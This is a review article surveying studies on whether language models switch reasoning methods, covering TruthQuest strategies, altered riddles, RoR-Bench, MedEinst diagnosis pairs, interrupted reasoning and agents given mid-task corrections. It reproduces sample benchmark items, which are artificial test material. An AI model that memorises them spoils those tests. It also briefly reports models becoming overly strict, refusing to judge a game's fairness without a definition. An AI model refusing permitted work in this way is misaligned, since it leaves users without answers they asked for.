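A model that can't change its method on request is unlikely to change it unprompted. In *Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wisniewski and colleagues (2025) tested this with logic puzzles on three small models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Most of their detailed results are for TruthQuest, a set of 2,400 puzzles in which every character either always lies or always tells the truth.

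In one puzzle, A claims that if C is truthful, then B is a liar. B claims that exactly one of A and C is truthful. C claims that A is truthful. The answer is that A and C are truthful and B is a liar. The researchers' instructions described four strategies, which might go like this:

| Strategy | What the model does | On this puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Supposition following | Assumes something and looks for a contradiction | Suppose C lies. Then A lies too, but A's claim comes out true, so C must be truthful |
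| Chain construction | Goes step by step, each step leading to the next | C's claim makes A and C the same type, so B's claim is false, so A's claim is true |
| Compound strategy | Combines statements into an intermediate conclusion and builds on it | C's and B's claims together show that B lies, and adding A's claim shows that A is truthful |
| Concatenation | Joins statements into one conclusion that covers them all | A and C are the same type, B lies, and A's claim is therefore true |

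The last three are nearly the same argument here, so it is hard to tell which one a model has used. The researchers read 100 responses for each instruction and labelled the strategy by hand. The table compares how often each strategy appeared with and without an instruction to use it. R1-Distill is a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

| Strategy | Phi-4, no instruction | Phi-4, instructed | R1-Distill, no instruction | R1-Distill, instructed |
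|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposition following | 88% | 99% | 64% | 81% |
| Compound strategy | 12% | 81% | 34% | 78% |
| Chain construction | 12% | 61% | 11% | 53% |
| Concatenation | 17% | 55% | 2% | 32% |

The models favoured one method but could often write in the style of another. Whether they reasoned differently is less clear, because the labelling rules relied partly on words such as "suppose" and "link". The instructions named each strategy and described its steps, so a model that repeated the instructions' vocabulary was more likely to count as following them.

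The instructions made almost no difference to overall accuracy. Phi-4 solved between 45.1% and 49.0% of the TruthQuest puzzles with the four strategies and 47.2% with no strategy specified. But different strategies worked on different puzzles, and at least one of the four produced the right answer on 82.9% of them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that picking the best strategy for each puzzle would raise accuracy by up to 40 percentage points.

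The largest average gap across all the TruthQuest puzzles was 37.8 points, measured against Phi-4's worst strategy. Against its best strategy, the gap was 33.9 points. On ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles about who lives in which house, the gap over the best single prompt was 10.4 points for Phi-4 and 4.4 for Qwen3-8B.

Even these smaller figures may have little to do with strategy. Four instructions give the model four attempts, and the researchers used a temperature of 0.6, so its answers varied by chance. If every puzzle were equally hard and each attempt had an independent 47.2% chance of success, the share solved at least once in four attempts would be

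$$1 - (1 - 0.472)^4 \approx 92\%$$

Real puzzles differ in difficulty, which lowers this figure, but it could easily still be around 83%. A fair comparison would use four attempts with the same instruction. The researchers ran the no-strategy prompt four times on each puzzle, but they don't report the corresponding figure in the paper's text.

Without an answer key, there also has to be a way to choose among the four answers. The researchers tried majority votes, the model's own confidence and a second model as a checker. The best of these methods raised Phi-4's TruthQuest score to 57.3% and R1-Distill's from 63.4% to 74.1%. The gains are useful, but repeated attempts with a single strategy might have produced them too.

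### Riddles without the trick

In ordinary use, nobody tells an agent which method to choose. For *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that it no longer needed a trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The solver has to explain how, and the usual answer is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and the answer is that Monday follows Sunday.

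A solver who checks the dates first can get both versions right. In the original, one night after Sunday is Monday, which contradicts the riddle, so "Sunday" must mean something else. The altered version has no contradiction, so there is no reason to look for another meaning. A solver who recognises the riddle and immediately answers with the horse's name skips the date check that distinguishes the two versions.

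The researchers asked nine models all 60 questions, ten times each, and requested one definite answer with a one-sentence explanation. They also gave 100 adults three riddles and three altered versions each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether each model's answer was right and whether its reasoning was literal or inventive (relying on a trick or an unusual interpretation). Two people judged the human answers the same way.

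| | Riddles right | Altered versions right | Inventive reasoning on riddles | Inventive reasoning on altered versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% | 82.7% | 49.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | 63.3% | 11.6% |

The models did better than people on the riddles but worse on the altered versions. They adjusted to the change, but less than people did. Their use of inventive reasoning fell by 33 percentage points, compared with 52 among people.

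When the models got an altered version wrong, they had used inventive reasoning in 90.8% of cases. This is weaker evidence that they chose the wrong method than it sounds, because the altered questions are so easy when taken literally that most errors are bound to come from inventive readings. One asks which is largest out of a tiny triangle, a medium circle and a large rectangle. The 49.7% in the table is more informative. People's errors on the riddles were more mixed. Reading the riddle literally accounted for 57.6% of them, and most of the rest must have come from looking for a trick and finding the wrong one.

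### Did the models remember the answers?

To find out whether the models already knew the riddles, the researchers gave them the first 40% of each riddle's words and asked for the rest, word for word. They counted a continuation as nearly verbatim if it scored at least 0.8 on ROUGE-L, a measure of the longest sequence of words that two texts share.

| Model | Riddles right | Altered versions right | Inventive reasoning on altered versions | Riddles completed nearly verbatim |
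|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 77.8% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 3.4% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 63.3% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 58.5% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 68.4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 63.7% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 37.3% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 41.8% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 36.0% | 10% |

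Models that could recite more riddles also solved more of them. This is weak evidence by itself, because a more capable model may be better at both. Fascendini and colleagues therefore ran a second analysis that allowed for differences between models and between riddles. The better a model could recite a particular riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. An increase of one standard deviation in recall multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.43 on the original riddle and by 0.76 on the altered version. If a model would otherwise be right half the time, its accuracy would be about 59% on the original and 43% on the altered version.

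This is the best evidence in the study that the models were recalling answers, because greater general ability should have helped with both versions. But the effect is moderate, and recall doesn't have to cause failure. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed as many riddles nearly verbatim as Claude Opus 4.6, but it got 86.0% of the altered versions right.

### Other reasons for the wrong answers

The researchers conclude that models respond to how a problem looks without evaluating what it requires. This conclusion is too strong, given several features of the test.

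The researchers report that none of the nine models used extended reasoning. The one-sentence explanation gave the models little room to notice a missing contradiction, whereas people had no time limit. The researchers turned extended reasoning off for Qwen3.5 because its requests kept timing out, and left the other models on their default settings. If any of those defaults included hidden reasoning, the models weren't working under equal conditions, which could help explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro did so much better than the rest.

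The wording also suggests a trick, because nine of the altered versions still ask how something is possible. People rarely ask how it is possible to arrive on Sunday, stay one night and leave on Monday, so a listener might reasonably look for a hidden meaning. Fascendini and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They accept that expecting a trick in a question that looks like a riddle may be statistically rational, but reply that the models still fail to check whether there is one. That is a fair reply, but the people had an advantage here too, because each of them answered a mixture of riddles and altered versions in one sitting and could learn that some had no trick. The models received every question separately.

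Some questions also allow both kinds of answer. The answer key allows a literal answer to eight of the 30 riddles and an inventive answer to four of the altered versions. In the question about the cowboy who leaves on Monday, a model can still correctly answer that his horse is called Sunday, because nothing in the question rules it out. The researchers had planned to accept only one answer per question but changed this after seeing the responses. The main result holds under both rules.

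### The same test with reasoning switched on

Some of these objections apply less to RoR-Bench, a Chinese-language benchmark that Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Recitation over Reasoning*. It has 158 pairs of text problems, most of them at primary-school level, and 57 pairs with images. Each altered problem had to have a different solution method from the original, as well as a different answer.

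For example, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h. They meet after $300/130 \approx 2.3$ hours. In the altered version they drive away from each other, so they never meet. The same division still gives 2.3 hours, but the solver has to realise that it no longer answers the question.

The researchers tested two models with and without long reasoning. GPT-4o judged the answers, and each score is an average over five attempts per text problem.

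| Model | Original problems | Altered problems |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 26.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, long reasoning | 80.0% | 25.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73.7% | 21.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, long reasoning | 81.9% | 23.8% |

Long reasoning improved scores on the original problems, especially for Gemini, but made little difference on the altered ones. OpenAI's o1, which always reasons at length, fell from 86.1% on the originals to 29.9% on the altered problems. These results make it less likely that the models in The Riddle Riddle failed only because they couldn't reason at length before answering. However, the results date from April 2025, and newer models may use their reasoning better.

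A model might also treat the altered detail as a typo and answer the original question. To test this, Yan and colleagues added a sentence telling the models that the problem was correct as written and should be taken literally. This raised o1's score on the altered problems to 41.0% and GPT-4.5's from 26.6% to 37.2%, but the average gap between original and altered problems across all models shrank only from 52 points to 47. The instruction also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems from 81.9% to 44.4%. The researchers found that models often became too strict about wording, for instance by refusing to say whether a game was fair without a definition of fairness.

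Examples helped too. When o1 was given five other altered problems with their solutions, it scored 43.9%. When it was given the original version of the problem with its solution and the instruction to read literally, it scored 49.4%. So o1 could solve many problems that it got wrong without a warning. This is only partly reassuring for someone who deploys an agent, because a customer with an unusual case won't tell the agent that it is unusual.

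The models did worst on 32 altered text problems that had no solution. None scored above 15%, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 3%. When Fan and colleagues removed a premise from maths problems, models also tended to answer instead of abstaining.

The size of the drop in such benchmarks depends on how people choose the problems. Yan and colleagues picked originals that leading models could already solve, which raises the score before the change. Selection was stronger for *Unpuzzles*, a set of well-known puzzles edited to have trivial solutions. According to *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), its writers were told to check that large models still gave the old solution, and to edit the puzzle again if they didn't. Failures on such a set show that models make this mistake, but not how often.

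### A detail that changes the diagnosis

The Einstellung effect is psychologists' term for sticking with a familiar method when a problem needs a different one. An airline assistant that refuses every economy customer, even one who booked 23 hours ago, would show this effect. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests for it in medical diagnosis, where mistakes matter more than in riddles.

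The researchers built 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. In one pair, a 22-year-old man has sudden, knife-like chest pain, a fast heartbeat, low blood oxygen and relatives who have had collapsed lungs. The two cases differ only in his own medical history. In the first, he has previously had a collapsed lung, and the right diagnosis is another collapsed lung. In the second, he has instead had a blood clot in a deep vein, so the right diagnosis is a pulmonary embolism, a clot that has travelled to the lungs. The model in the researchers' example diagnosed a collapsed lung both times.

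Let $x^c$ be the first case, $x^t$ the altered case and $y$ the right diagnosis for the first. A model $f$ shows the effect on a pair if

$$f(x^c) = y \quad \text{and} \quad f(x^t) = y$$

The bias trap rate is the share of pairs on which this happens, counting only pairs where the model diagnosed the first case correctly. A model that never recognises a collapsed lung therefore gets no credit for avoiding the trap. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published scores.

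| Model | First case right | Kept the old diagnosis | Changed to the right one | Changed to a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 52% | 29% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 61% | 20% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 43% | 29% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42% | 46% | 27% | 27% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 43% | 29% | 27% |

All the models had instructions to reason step by step, and some, such as DeepSeek-R1, reason at length anyway, so a lack of reasoning can't explain these results. However, the cases were unusually hard. The researchers selected patient records for which the right diagnosis and its closest rival were almost equally probable, and even the best plain model diagnosed only about half of the first cases correctly. Some repeated diagnoses may therefore reflect ordinary uncertainty rather than a fixed habit. The altered cases seem sound, since four doctors checked 1,500 of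 the pairs and approved 96.1%.

Chen and colleagues argue that more capable models are more prone to the effect because they have learned common patterns too well. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results fit this, but GPT-5 got both diagnoses right in a larger share of pairs than any other model they compared. The Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters kept the old diagnosis in 54% of pairs, compared with 43% for both the 32-billion and 235-billion models. The data support only the weaker claim that greater ability doesn't remove the effect.

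The researchers also built an agent on Qwen3-32B that lists the patient's symptoms separately from its first guess, searches medical databases for evidence that distinguishes the likely diseases, and penalises a diagnosis if an expected symptom is missing. When it got the first case in a pair right, it switched to the correct diagnosis for the second 36% of the time, compared with 29% for the plain model. Letting the agent learn from 853 training cases raised its accuracy on the first cases from 55% to 69%, but didn't make it better at noticing the detail that should change the diagnosis. Its share of correct switches stayed about the same, at 35%.

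### How to detect a change of method

All of these studies need a way to tell which method a model used. The easiest is to search its response for telltale words. "Suppose" often introduces a supposition, but a model can write it in passing and then solve the problem another way. Zhang and colleagues treated such words as clues and had people read the responses, telling them to ignore any brief assumption that the model didn't develop.

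Human coding is slow, so Fascendini and colleagues used a language model for their 5,400 responses and had a person code 240 of them independently. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is how often the two coders agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. For the type of reasoning, kappa was between 0.81 and 0.83. If each coder called half of the responses inventive, chance agreement would be 50% and a kappa of 0.82 would mean that they agreed on 91%. This is slightly better than the agreement between the two people who coded the human answers, who reached 0.77 to 0.78.

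But two coders can agree and still be wrong about what happened inside the model. In the main analysis, the judge also saw a list of acceptable answers, each labelled literal or inventive. If a response matched a literal answer, the judge had an obvious reason to label the reasoning literal too. The strategy measure is therefore not fully independent of the accuracy measure, and the two could be expected to correlate.

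The labels can be debatable. In one riddle, the solver reads a sentence about a railroad crossing and must then spell "that" without any R's. The trick is that "that" means the word itself, not the sentence. In the altered version, the solver must spell it without any T's, and the official answer is that this is impossible because "that" contains a T. The answer key labels this answer literal, even though it relies on the same interpretation as the original trick.

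When a model's reasoning is longer, people classifying its failures have more to read. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the failures of three reasoning models by how the model handled the decisive detail, and people checked a sample. In more than 35% of GPT-5's own failures, its reasoning never mentioned the detail. In others, it mentioned the detail but didn't analyse it enough, or explained it away. Each kind of failure may need a different fix. A step that lists every symptom, for example, could help when the model never mentions the detail.

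More switching isn't necessarily better. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) studied how open models reason about mathematical problems, most of them unsolved. The models switched strategies more often on harder problems, and weaker models switched more than stronger ones. Planning and checking made up more of the text in correct responses, while exploration made up more of it in incorrect ones. Difficulty may cause both the switching and the failure, so these findings don't show that switching does harm, but they do mean that the number of switches is not a reliable measure of flexibility.

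The number of steps is also a poor measure of fixed habits. *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o often needed several steps for maths problems that people can solve in one, and took this as a sign of such habits. But a model might write out extra steps for other reasons, for instance because it makes fewer mistakes that way.

### A new answer from the old method

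A model can change its answer without changing its method. A tester who checks only whether the answer changes avoids interpreting the reasoning, but can't tell whether the method changed. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) contains 149 versions of 25 well-known puzzles, altered to change the solution but preserve the structure of the reasoning. A model can therefore solve the original and the altered version with the same method. Likewise, in MedEinst, a doctor who weighs all the evidence each time will reach two different diagnoses by the same procedure.

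A model could also use a new method and arrive at the old answer by mistake, or remember the answers to both versions. Memorization becomes more likely after researchers publish their questions, because later models may train on them. A future model could answer all 30 altered riddles correctly and still look for a trick in a new one.

The booking made 23 hours ago separated the two airline assistants because their methods gave different answers, and a riddle can do the same. Suppose the cowboy rides in on Sunday, stays seven nights and rides out on Sunday. The days are the same as in the original riddle, but seven nights is a full week, so the horse's name isn't needed to explain them. If he stays three nights instead, the tester can ask which day he leaves. A model that counts the nights will say Wednesday, while one that has only memorised the published pair may say Sunday or Monday. By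 asking many such questions several times each, a tester could rule out simple recall, although more than one method of counting might still fit the answers.

None of these models received feedback on whether their answers were right, either. The results concern how a model first chooses a method, but don't show whether an agent would abandon that method after a tool it relied on started to fail.

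## Changing the task while the model is reasoning

In the riddle and diagnosis tests, the detail that calls for a different answer is there from the start, but users often supply such details later. A customer might ask for the cheapest flight on Tuesday and then, while the assistant is still comparing fares, write that she meant Wednesday. The assistant has to drop some of its work, keep the rest and finish with the new date. To test this, researchers stop a model partway through its reasoning, insert some text and let it continue.

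### Cutting the reasoning in two

Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, do this in two stages. First, the model $M$ answers a question $q$ without interruption, and the researchers record its full reasoning. They cut the recording at a fraction $X$ of its length and keep the first part, $r_{:X}$. In the second stage, the model receives the question, its own partial reasoning and an interruption $i$, and continues from there:

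$$M(q, r_{:X}, i) \mapsto (r'_{X:}, a')$$

Here $r'_{X:}$ is the rest of the reasoning and $a'$ is the final answer. If the full reasoning was 2,000 tokens long and $X$ is 0.3, the model continues after token 600. Accuracy then depends on the cut point:

$$A_i(X) = \Pr[a' = a^* \mid X, i]$$

where $a^*$ is the correct answer. The researchers used five cut points, from 0.1 to 0.9. They also counted the tokens that the model wrote after the interruption, because continuing saves nothing if the model starts all over again.

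One of their problems, slightly simplified, shows the three kinds of interruption. A school lets 12 students from each of four grades try an escape room. They go in six at a time, and each group takes 45 minutes. How long will it take for everyone to have a turn? The 48 students make eight groups, so the answer is 360 minutes. Suppose the interruption comes just after the model has worked out that there are 48 students.

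| Interruption | What the model receives | Right answer | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to answer now | A marker that closes its reasoning | 360 minutes | It guesses, or does the remaining sums inside its answer |
| Request to hurry | A sentence about the user's limited time | 360 minutes | It stops at once and gets the answer wrong |
| Update | A correction: ten students per grade, eight at a time | 225 minutes | It still answers 360 |

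After the update there are 40 students in five groups. A tester could also use wrong answers to work out which part of the update the model missed. A model that answers 315 probably changed the number of students but kept the groups of six, and one that answers 270 probably updated the groups but kept the original number of students.

For the first two kinds of interruption, the researchers used ordinary benchmark problems. For updates, they altered each problem and wrote a correction that restored the original. The model therefore gets the right information late, unlike in Fan and colleagues' test, which never supplied the missing fact. GPT-5 drafted the changes, and the researchers checked every one and left over 80% unchanged. They asked GPT-5 to change at least four details in each maths problem where possible, so these updates may be more demanding than a typical user's correction.

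A model that had memorised the original problem could give the right answer without reading the update. To check for this, the researchers gave the models the altered problems with no update. The models almost never produced the original answers, so memorisation can't explain much of their success.

### Leaked reasoning, early stops and ignored updates

The main results cover three open models with 8 to 24 billion parameters: Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-20b and Magistral Small 1.2. The easier maths problems came from the GSM8K and MATH-500 benchmarks. The harder tasks were 2024 and 2025 AIME competition problems and recent programming problems from LiveCodeBench.

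When the researchers told a model to answer immediately, accuracy generally rose with $X$, as expected if partial reasoning is useful. But on the harder tasks, answers were up to ten times as long as usual when the reasoning was cut off early, because the models kept reasoning inside the answer. The researchers call this reasoning leakage. In programming tasks, the reasoning often moved into code comments. One program printed in the paper has a long series of these comments, and in several the model writes that it is stuck. When the researchers also forced the model to begin its answer in the required format, maths answers tended to become shorter and less accurate, but programs changed little.

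Leakage affects measurements as well as users who want faster answers. Developers often plot a model's accuracy against the length of its reasoning. If they don't count reasoning that leaked into the answer, a model stopped early looks more efficient than it is.

Requests to hurry did little harm on the easier maths problems but lowered accuracy by up to 30% on the harder tasks. The researchers attribute most of this to what they call panic, when a model closes its reasoning almost immediately. Their rule counts a case as panic if the model uses less than 1% of its remaining context (the amount of text it can still process) before it stops reasoning. People agreed with the rule on 90% of 50 samples. These are the rates for gpt-oss-20b:

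| Cut point | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 27.2% | 30.5% | 18.8% | 11.1% | 4.6% |
| Programming | 5.0% | 8.3% | 7.1% | 6.0% | 4.9% |

Qwen3-8B did this in only 3.8% of competition problems at the 0.3 cut, so the problem is much more common in some models than in others. The larger gpt-oss-120b did it in 52.8% of cases, more often than gpt-oss-20b at 30.7%.

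"Panic" may be the wrong word for some of these cases. The researchers put the request inside the model's reasoning, in the first person, and ended it with a promise to deliver the solution "without delay", so a model that then stops reasoning is arguably following the request.

The paper's example also suggests that missing reasoning isn't always the cause of the error. In a lottery problem, gpt-oss had already worked out that 115 of 210 possible draws win a prize and that one of those wins the grand prize, so the chance of a grand prize, given any prize, is 1/115. After the request to hurry, the model wrote the same counts correctly but simplified $\frac{1/210}{115/210}$ to 1/105. A final check might have caught this slip.

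Updates lowered accuracy the most, by up to 60% when they came late. At the 0.3 cut, GPT-5 classified roughly 80% of the errors as self-doubt, in which the model questions whether the update is right and continues with the original problem. People agreed with GPT-5's classification on 88% of 50 samples. Self-doubt was more common in maths than in programming, and rare in gpt-oss-20b. It occurred even though the initial instructions told the models to expect updates and incorporate them.

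One of the paper's examples of self-doubt is unreliable. It pairs a question about the corners of an octagon with a response about colouring a grid of squares, then marks the response wrong against the answer to the octagon question. This looks like an editing mistake, and it doesn't mean the scores are wrong.

A user who interrupts a model can't know whether it is 30% or 90% of the way through its reasoning, so Wu and colleagues grouped the competition problems by difficulty and repeated the analysis using absolute lengths instead of percentages. Models still recovered less well from later updates. Telling the model to answer immediately lowered accuracy most on problems of medium difficulty. It had little effect on the easiest problems, and accuracy on the hardest was already low.

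### How a short prompt changed the results

To reduce self-doubt, the researchers surrounded the update with a few sentences in the model's own voice, such as "I have verified that the update is provided by the user." This removed the loss on GSM8K and MATH-500 but only reduced it on the competition and programming problems. Qwen3 remained especially fragile in programming. A paraphrase of the added sentences worked about as well.

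The gain on easier problems suggests that the models could revise their work but often didn't treat the correction as genuine. On harder problems, accepting the correction may not be enough. The escape-room problem only requires the model to redo three short sums, but in a competition problem a new number can invalidate a whole line of argument, and the model has to find every step that depended on the old one. The study didn't test this explanation.

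Even with the added sentences, continuing usually took fewer tokens in total than starting again. On programming tasks, gpt-oss-20b never used more than 110% of the tokens it needed without an update, so interrupting is better than restarting, at least for this model.

In the main test, the correction appears in the middle of the model's own reasoning, where users don't normally write. When the researchers closed the reasoning and sent the correction as an ordinary user message, the models did better than with the bare correction, though slightly worse than with the added sentences. The comparison is rough because Qwen3 and Magistral often got the format wrong after such a message. Still, the largest losses probably overstate the effect of a correction sent as a user message.

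The added sentences are a seriously flawed remedy because they claim that somebody has verified the update when nobody has, and a false correction could include the same claim. Every update in Wu and colleagues' test is true, so a model that accepts every correction with this wording would do well on it.

### Starting the reasoning with unhelpful text

In another test, the model should ignore the inserted text. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, wrote the beginning of the model's reasoning, using four kinds of text, and let the model continue. In their example, the question gives six values of a degree-5 polynomial $p(x)$ and asks for $p(8)$, which is 3/56.

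| Inserted text | In the example | Recognition | Accuracy after insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | Phrases such as "let me break this down" with no content | Good | Fell |
| Irrelevant | Reasoning about a question on photosynthesis | Good | Fell sharply |
| Misdirecting | A calculation of $p(6)$ for a polynomial of degree 3 | Fairly good | Fell sharply with the full text |
| Incorrect | A faulty solution that ends in 1/9 | Poor | Fell sharply |

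To measure recognition separately, the researchers showed the model a question and a piece of reasoning and asked, for instance, whether the reasoning was for that question or a different one. They used 2,064 questions in science, maths and programming to test five models, which had 7 to 70 billion parameters and were trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

Larger models were better at recognising unhelpful text, and the large ones recognised irrelevant text almost perfectly. Models were much worse at recovering from unhelpful text. In the most extreme case, a model lost 92% of its normal accuracy when the text was inserted.

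The two tasks differ in prompting as well as difficulty. In the recognition test, the researchers told the model what to look for and started its reasoning with a statement that it needed to judge the text. In the recovery test, nothing prompted it to check. The results therefore show that a model that can make a check when asked may not make it unprompted. Similarly, an airline assistant could state the 24-hour rule when asked but fail to apply it otherwise.

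When the researchers inserted only the first 10% of a piece of reasoning about an unrelated question, the smallest model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest. Two other model families showed a similar pattern, with larger models doing either no better than smaller ones or worse. The pattern faded with longer irrelevant texts.

The researchers read 30 failures of the 70-billion-parameter model. In 28, the model carried on with the unrelated question. In 29, it reconsidered at least once, but only to check a step in the work it was already doing, so a tester who counted words such as "wait" as signs of recovery would have been badly misled. Among 30 successes, the model identified in its reasoning that it was on the wrong question in 16, returned to the right one only while writing its answer in nine, and was right by luck in five.

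Yang and colleagues also tried two kinds of reminder. A general instruction to look for mistakes changed accuracy by between −5 and +2 percentage points. Adding "But wait, let me think again" straight after the inserted text worked better, raising accuracy by 15 to 34 points for incorrect text and full-length misdirecting text, and by 2 to 13 points for the other kinds of inserted text. Accuracy with incorrect and full-length misdirecting text still reached at most about half its normal level.

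### When models do recover

A later study, *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026), found much better recovery, close to perfect in most cases. The researchers tested nine open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They let each model begin solving a problem correctly, then changed its reasoning at one of five points. The changes included random characters, a Wikipedia paragraph, a false fact, a wrong step and the opening of some unrelated reasoning. Each model continued eight times from each change, and the researchers counted a problem as recovered if at least five of the answers were right.

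They criticise Yang and colleagues' design as less realistic, because the inserted text replaces the model's own reasoning and resembles an attack. Their own design is easier because the model has usually done some correct work before the change, most changes affect only a single step, and the test includes only problems that every model had already solved.

Their data also weakly support the earlier finding. On logic problems, they added the word "Wait" after each change. This raised the models' average recovery rate by 20.5 percentage points when unrelated reasoning came a tenth of the way in, but by only 6.7 points at the last cut point. So the average recovery rate at the early point was at most 79.5% without the extra word. Unrelated text near the start is therefore a problem even for models that recover well elsewhere.

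The two studies disagree more directly about model size. In the later one, larger models generally recovered better. But its weakest model had 1.5 billion parameters, while Yang and colleagues tested recovery only in models with at least 7 billion. EXAONE Deep 32B, one of the larger models in the later study, was unusually vulnerable to unrelated reasoning, and Yang and colleagues had found the same weakness in that model's family. Larger models therefore appear to cope better with most kinds of disturbance, with the possible exception of short irrelevant openings.

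Recovery can also lengthen the reasoning. A Wikipedia paragraph made the reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter model 124% longer on average, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model's 665% longer.

Changing the style of the reasoning did more harm than false statements did. When the researchers had another model paraphrase the reasoning so far, the paraphrase kept the meaning but removed many expressions of doubt. The models then continued in the same confident style, with doubtful sentences making up 7.6% of what followed, compared with 15.3% in ordinary reasoning. Accuracy fell more consistently than after any other change.

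In this study, where the inserted text was mostly false or irrelevant, models that expressed doubt about it were slightly more likely to recover. In Wu and colleagues' study, the inserted text was true, and doubting it was the main cause of failure. A fair test of judgement would need both true and false insertions. In the escape-room problem, the tester could insert the user's real correction in some runs and, in others, a false statement that 48 students make seven groups of six. A model that believes everything would fail the runs with the false statement, and one that trusts nothing would fail the runs with the real correction.

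### Interrupting an agent

Outsiders can't run these tests properly on most closed models because the providers don't let them edit the reasoning. As a substitute, Wu and colleagues switched off GPT-5.4 Mini's internal reasoning and had it write its thinking in its visible answer. All three kinds of failure appeared, but the model was far less capable in this mode than in normal use, so the result is weak evidence about its internal reasoning.

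Their tasks were also single questions with no tools. An agent that reads a correction might already have acted on the old request, for instance by booking the Tuesday flight. The customer would then have the wrong ticket even if the agent's reasoning was perfect.

However, a deployed agent doesn't normally receive updates while it is reasoning. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a message that the user sends during a task waits in a queue, and Anthropic's coding agent reads it as soon as the running tool calls finish. If the user interrupts instead, the agent drops the rest of its current turn. A tester can imitate the queue without access to the model's reasoning.

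*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents, including closed ones, in roughly this way on 165 tasks, using copies of websites such as an online shop, a forum and a map. The agent first completed a run on the initial request. The researchers then replayed the first 60% of its actions, added a message from the user and let the agent continue. The message added a missing detail, revised a wrong one or retracted an unnecessary one.

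The first figure in each cell of the table is the success rate for agents that received the message. The second is the rate for agents that never received it but still had to meet the final request. Both rates are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% / 13% | 54% / 2% | 52% / 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% / 13% | 41% / 4% | 39% / 26% |
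| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% / 8% | 37% / 5% | 38% / 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% / 12% | 26% / 2% | 30% / 16% |
| Qwen3 | 27% / 8% | 26% / 1% | 28% / 20% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% / 8% | 18% / 2% | 19% / 13% |

The agents clearly used the messages. But the comparison doesn't support Zou and colleagues' other conclusion, that handling interruptions remains difficult, because it includes no runs in which the agent had the complete request from the start. Claude Opus 4.5 might have solved about 55% of the tasks under that condition too, in which case the late message didn't lower its success rate.

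Their case study gives better evidence of a problem specific to agents. Unlike a model answering a maths question, an agent must correct what it has done on the website as well as its reasoning. In the case study, a user asks whether it is quicker to walk or drive to Carnegie Mellon University. The agent opens the map, enters a starting point and calculates the route. The user then says that the trip starts at Randyland, a museum in Pittsburgh. In the failed run, the agent leaves the old starting point in the form and reports times for the wrong journey. In the successful run, it corrects the starting point and recalculates the route.

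The results on timing are harder to use. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 47% of tasks when the message came a fifth of the way through and 57% when it came at four-fifths. Late updates had the opposite effect in maths, and Zou and colleagues suggest that strong models can reuse their earlier progress. They report that weaker models did worse with late messages. However, the scores for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 are identical on every website at three of the four positions. At the 60% position, Haiku's score in this table is 28%, compared with 38% in the main results for additions. Zou and colleagues probably copied a block of figures by mistake, so the claim about weaker models needs a new test.

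Newer work on coding agents includes some of the missing controls. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) compares agents given the whole specification at the start with agents given the requirements for the same task one at a time. *SWE-Shift* (2026) controls when a change occurs and makes sure the agent can still complete the task afterwards. In *SWE-Touch* (2026), a simulated user edits the code while the agent is working on it, so the agent has to handle a change in its environment as well as in its instructions.

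## Changing which tool works without telling the agent

When a company replaces the service behind a tool, the agent may get no message about the change, and the only sign is that calls that used to work now fail. Psychologists have used a card game since the 1940s to study how people cope with unannounced changes.

### A card game in which the rule changes

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test (WCST), the player matches each new card to one of four others. The cards differ in the colour, shape and number of their symbols. Only one of these features counts, and the player has to work out which from feedback on whether each match was correct. After a run of correct matches, the feature that counts changes without warning.

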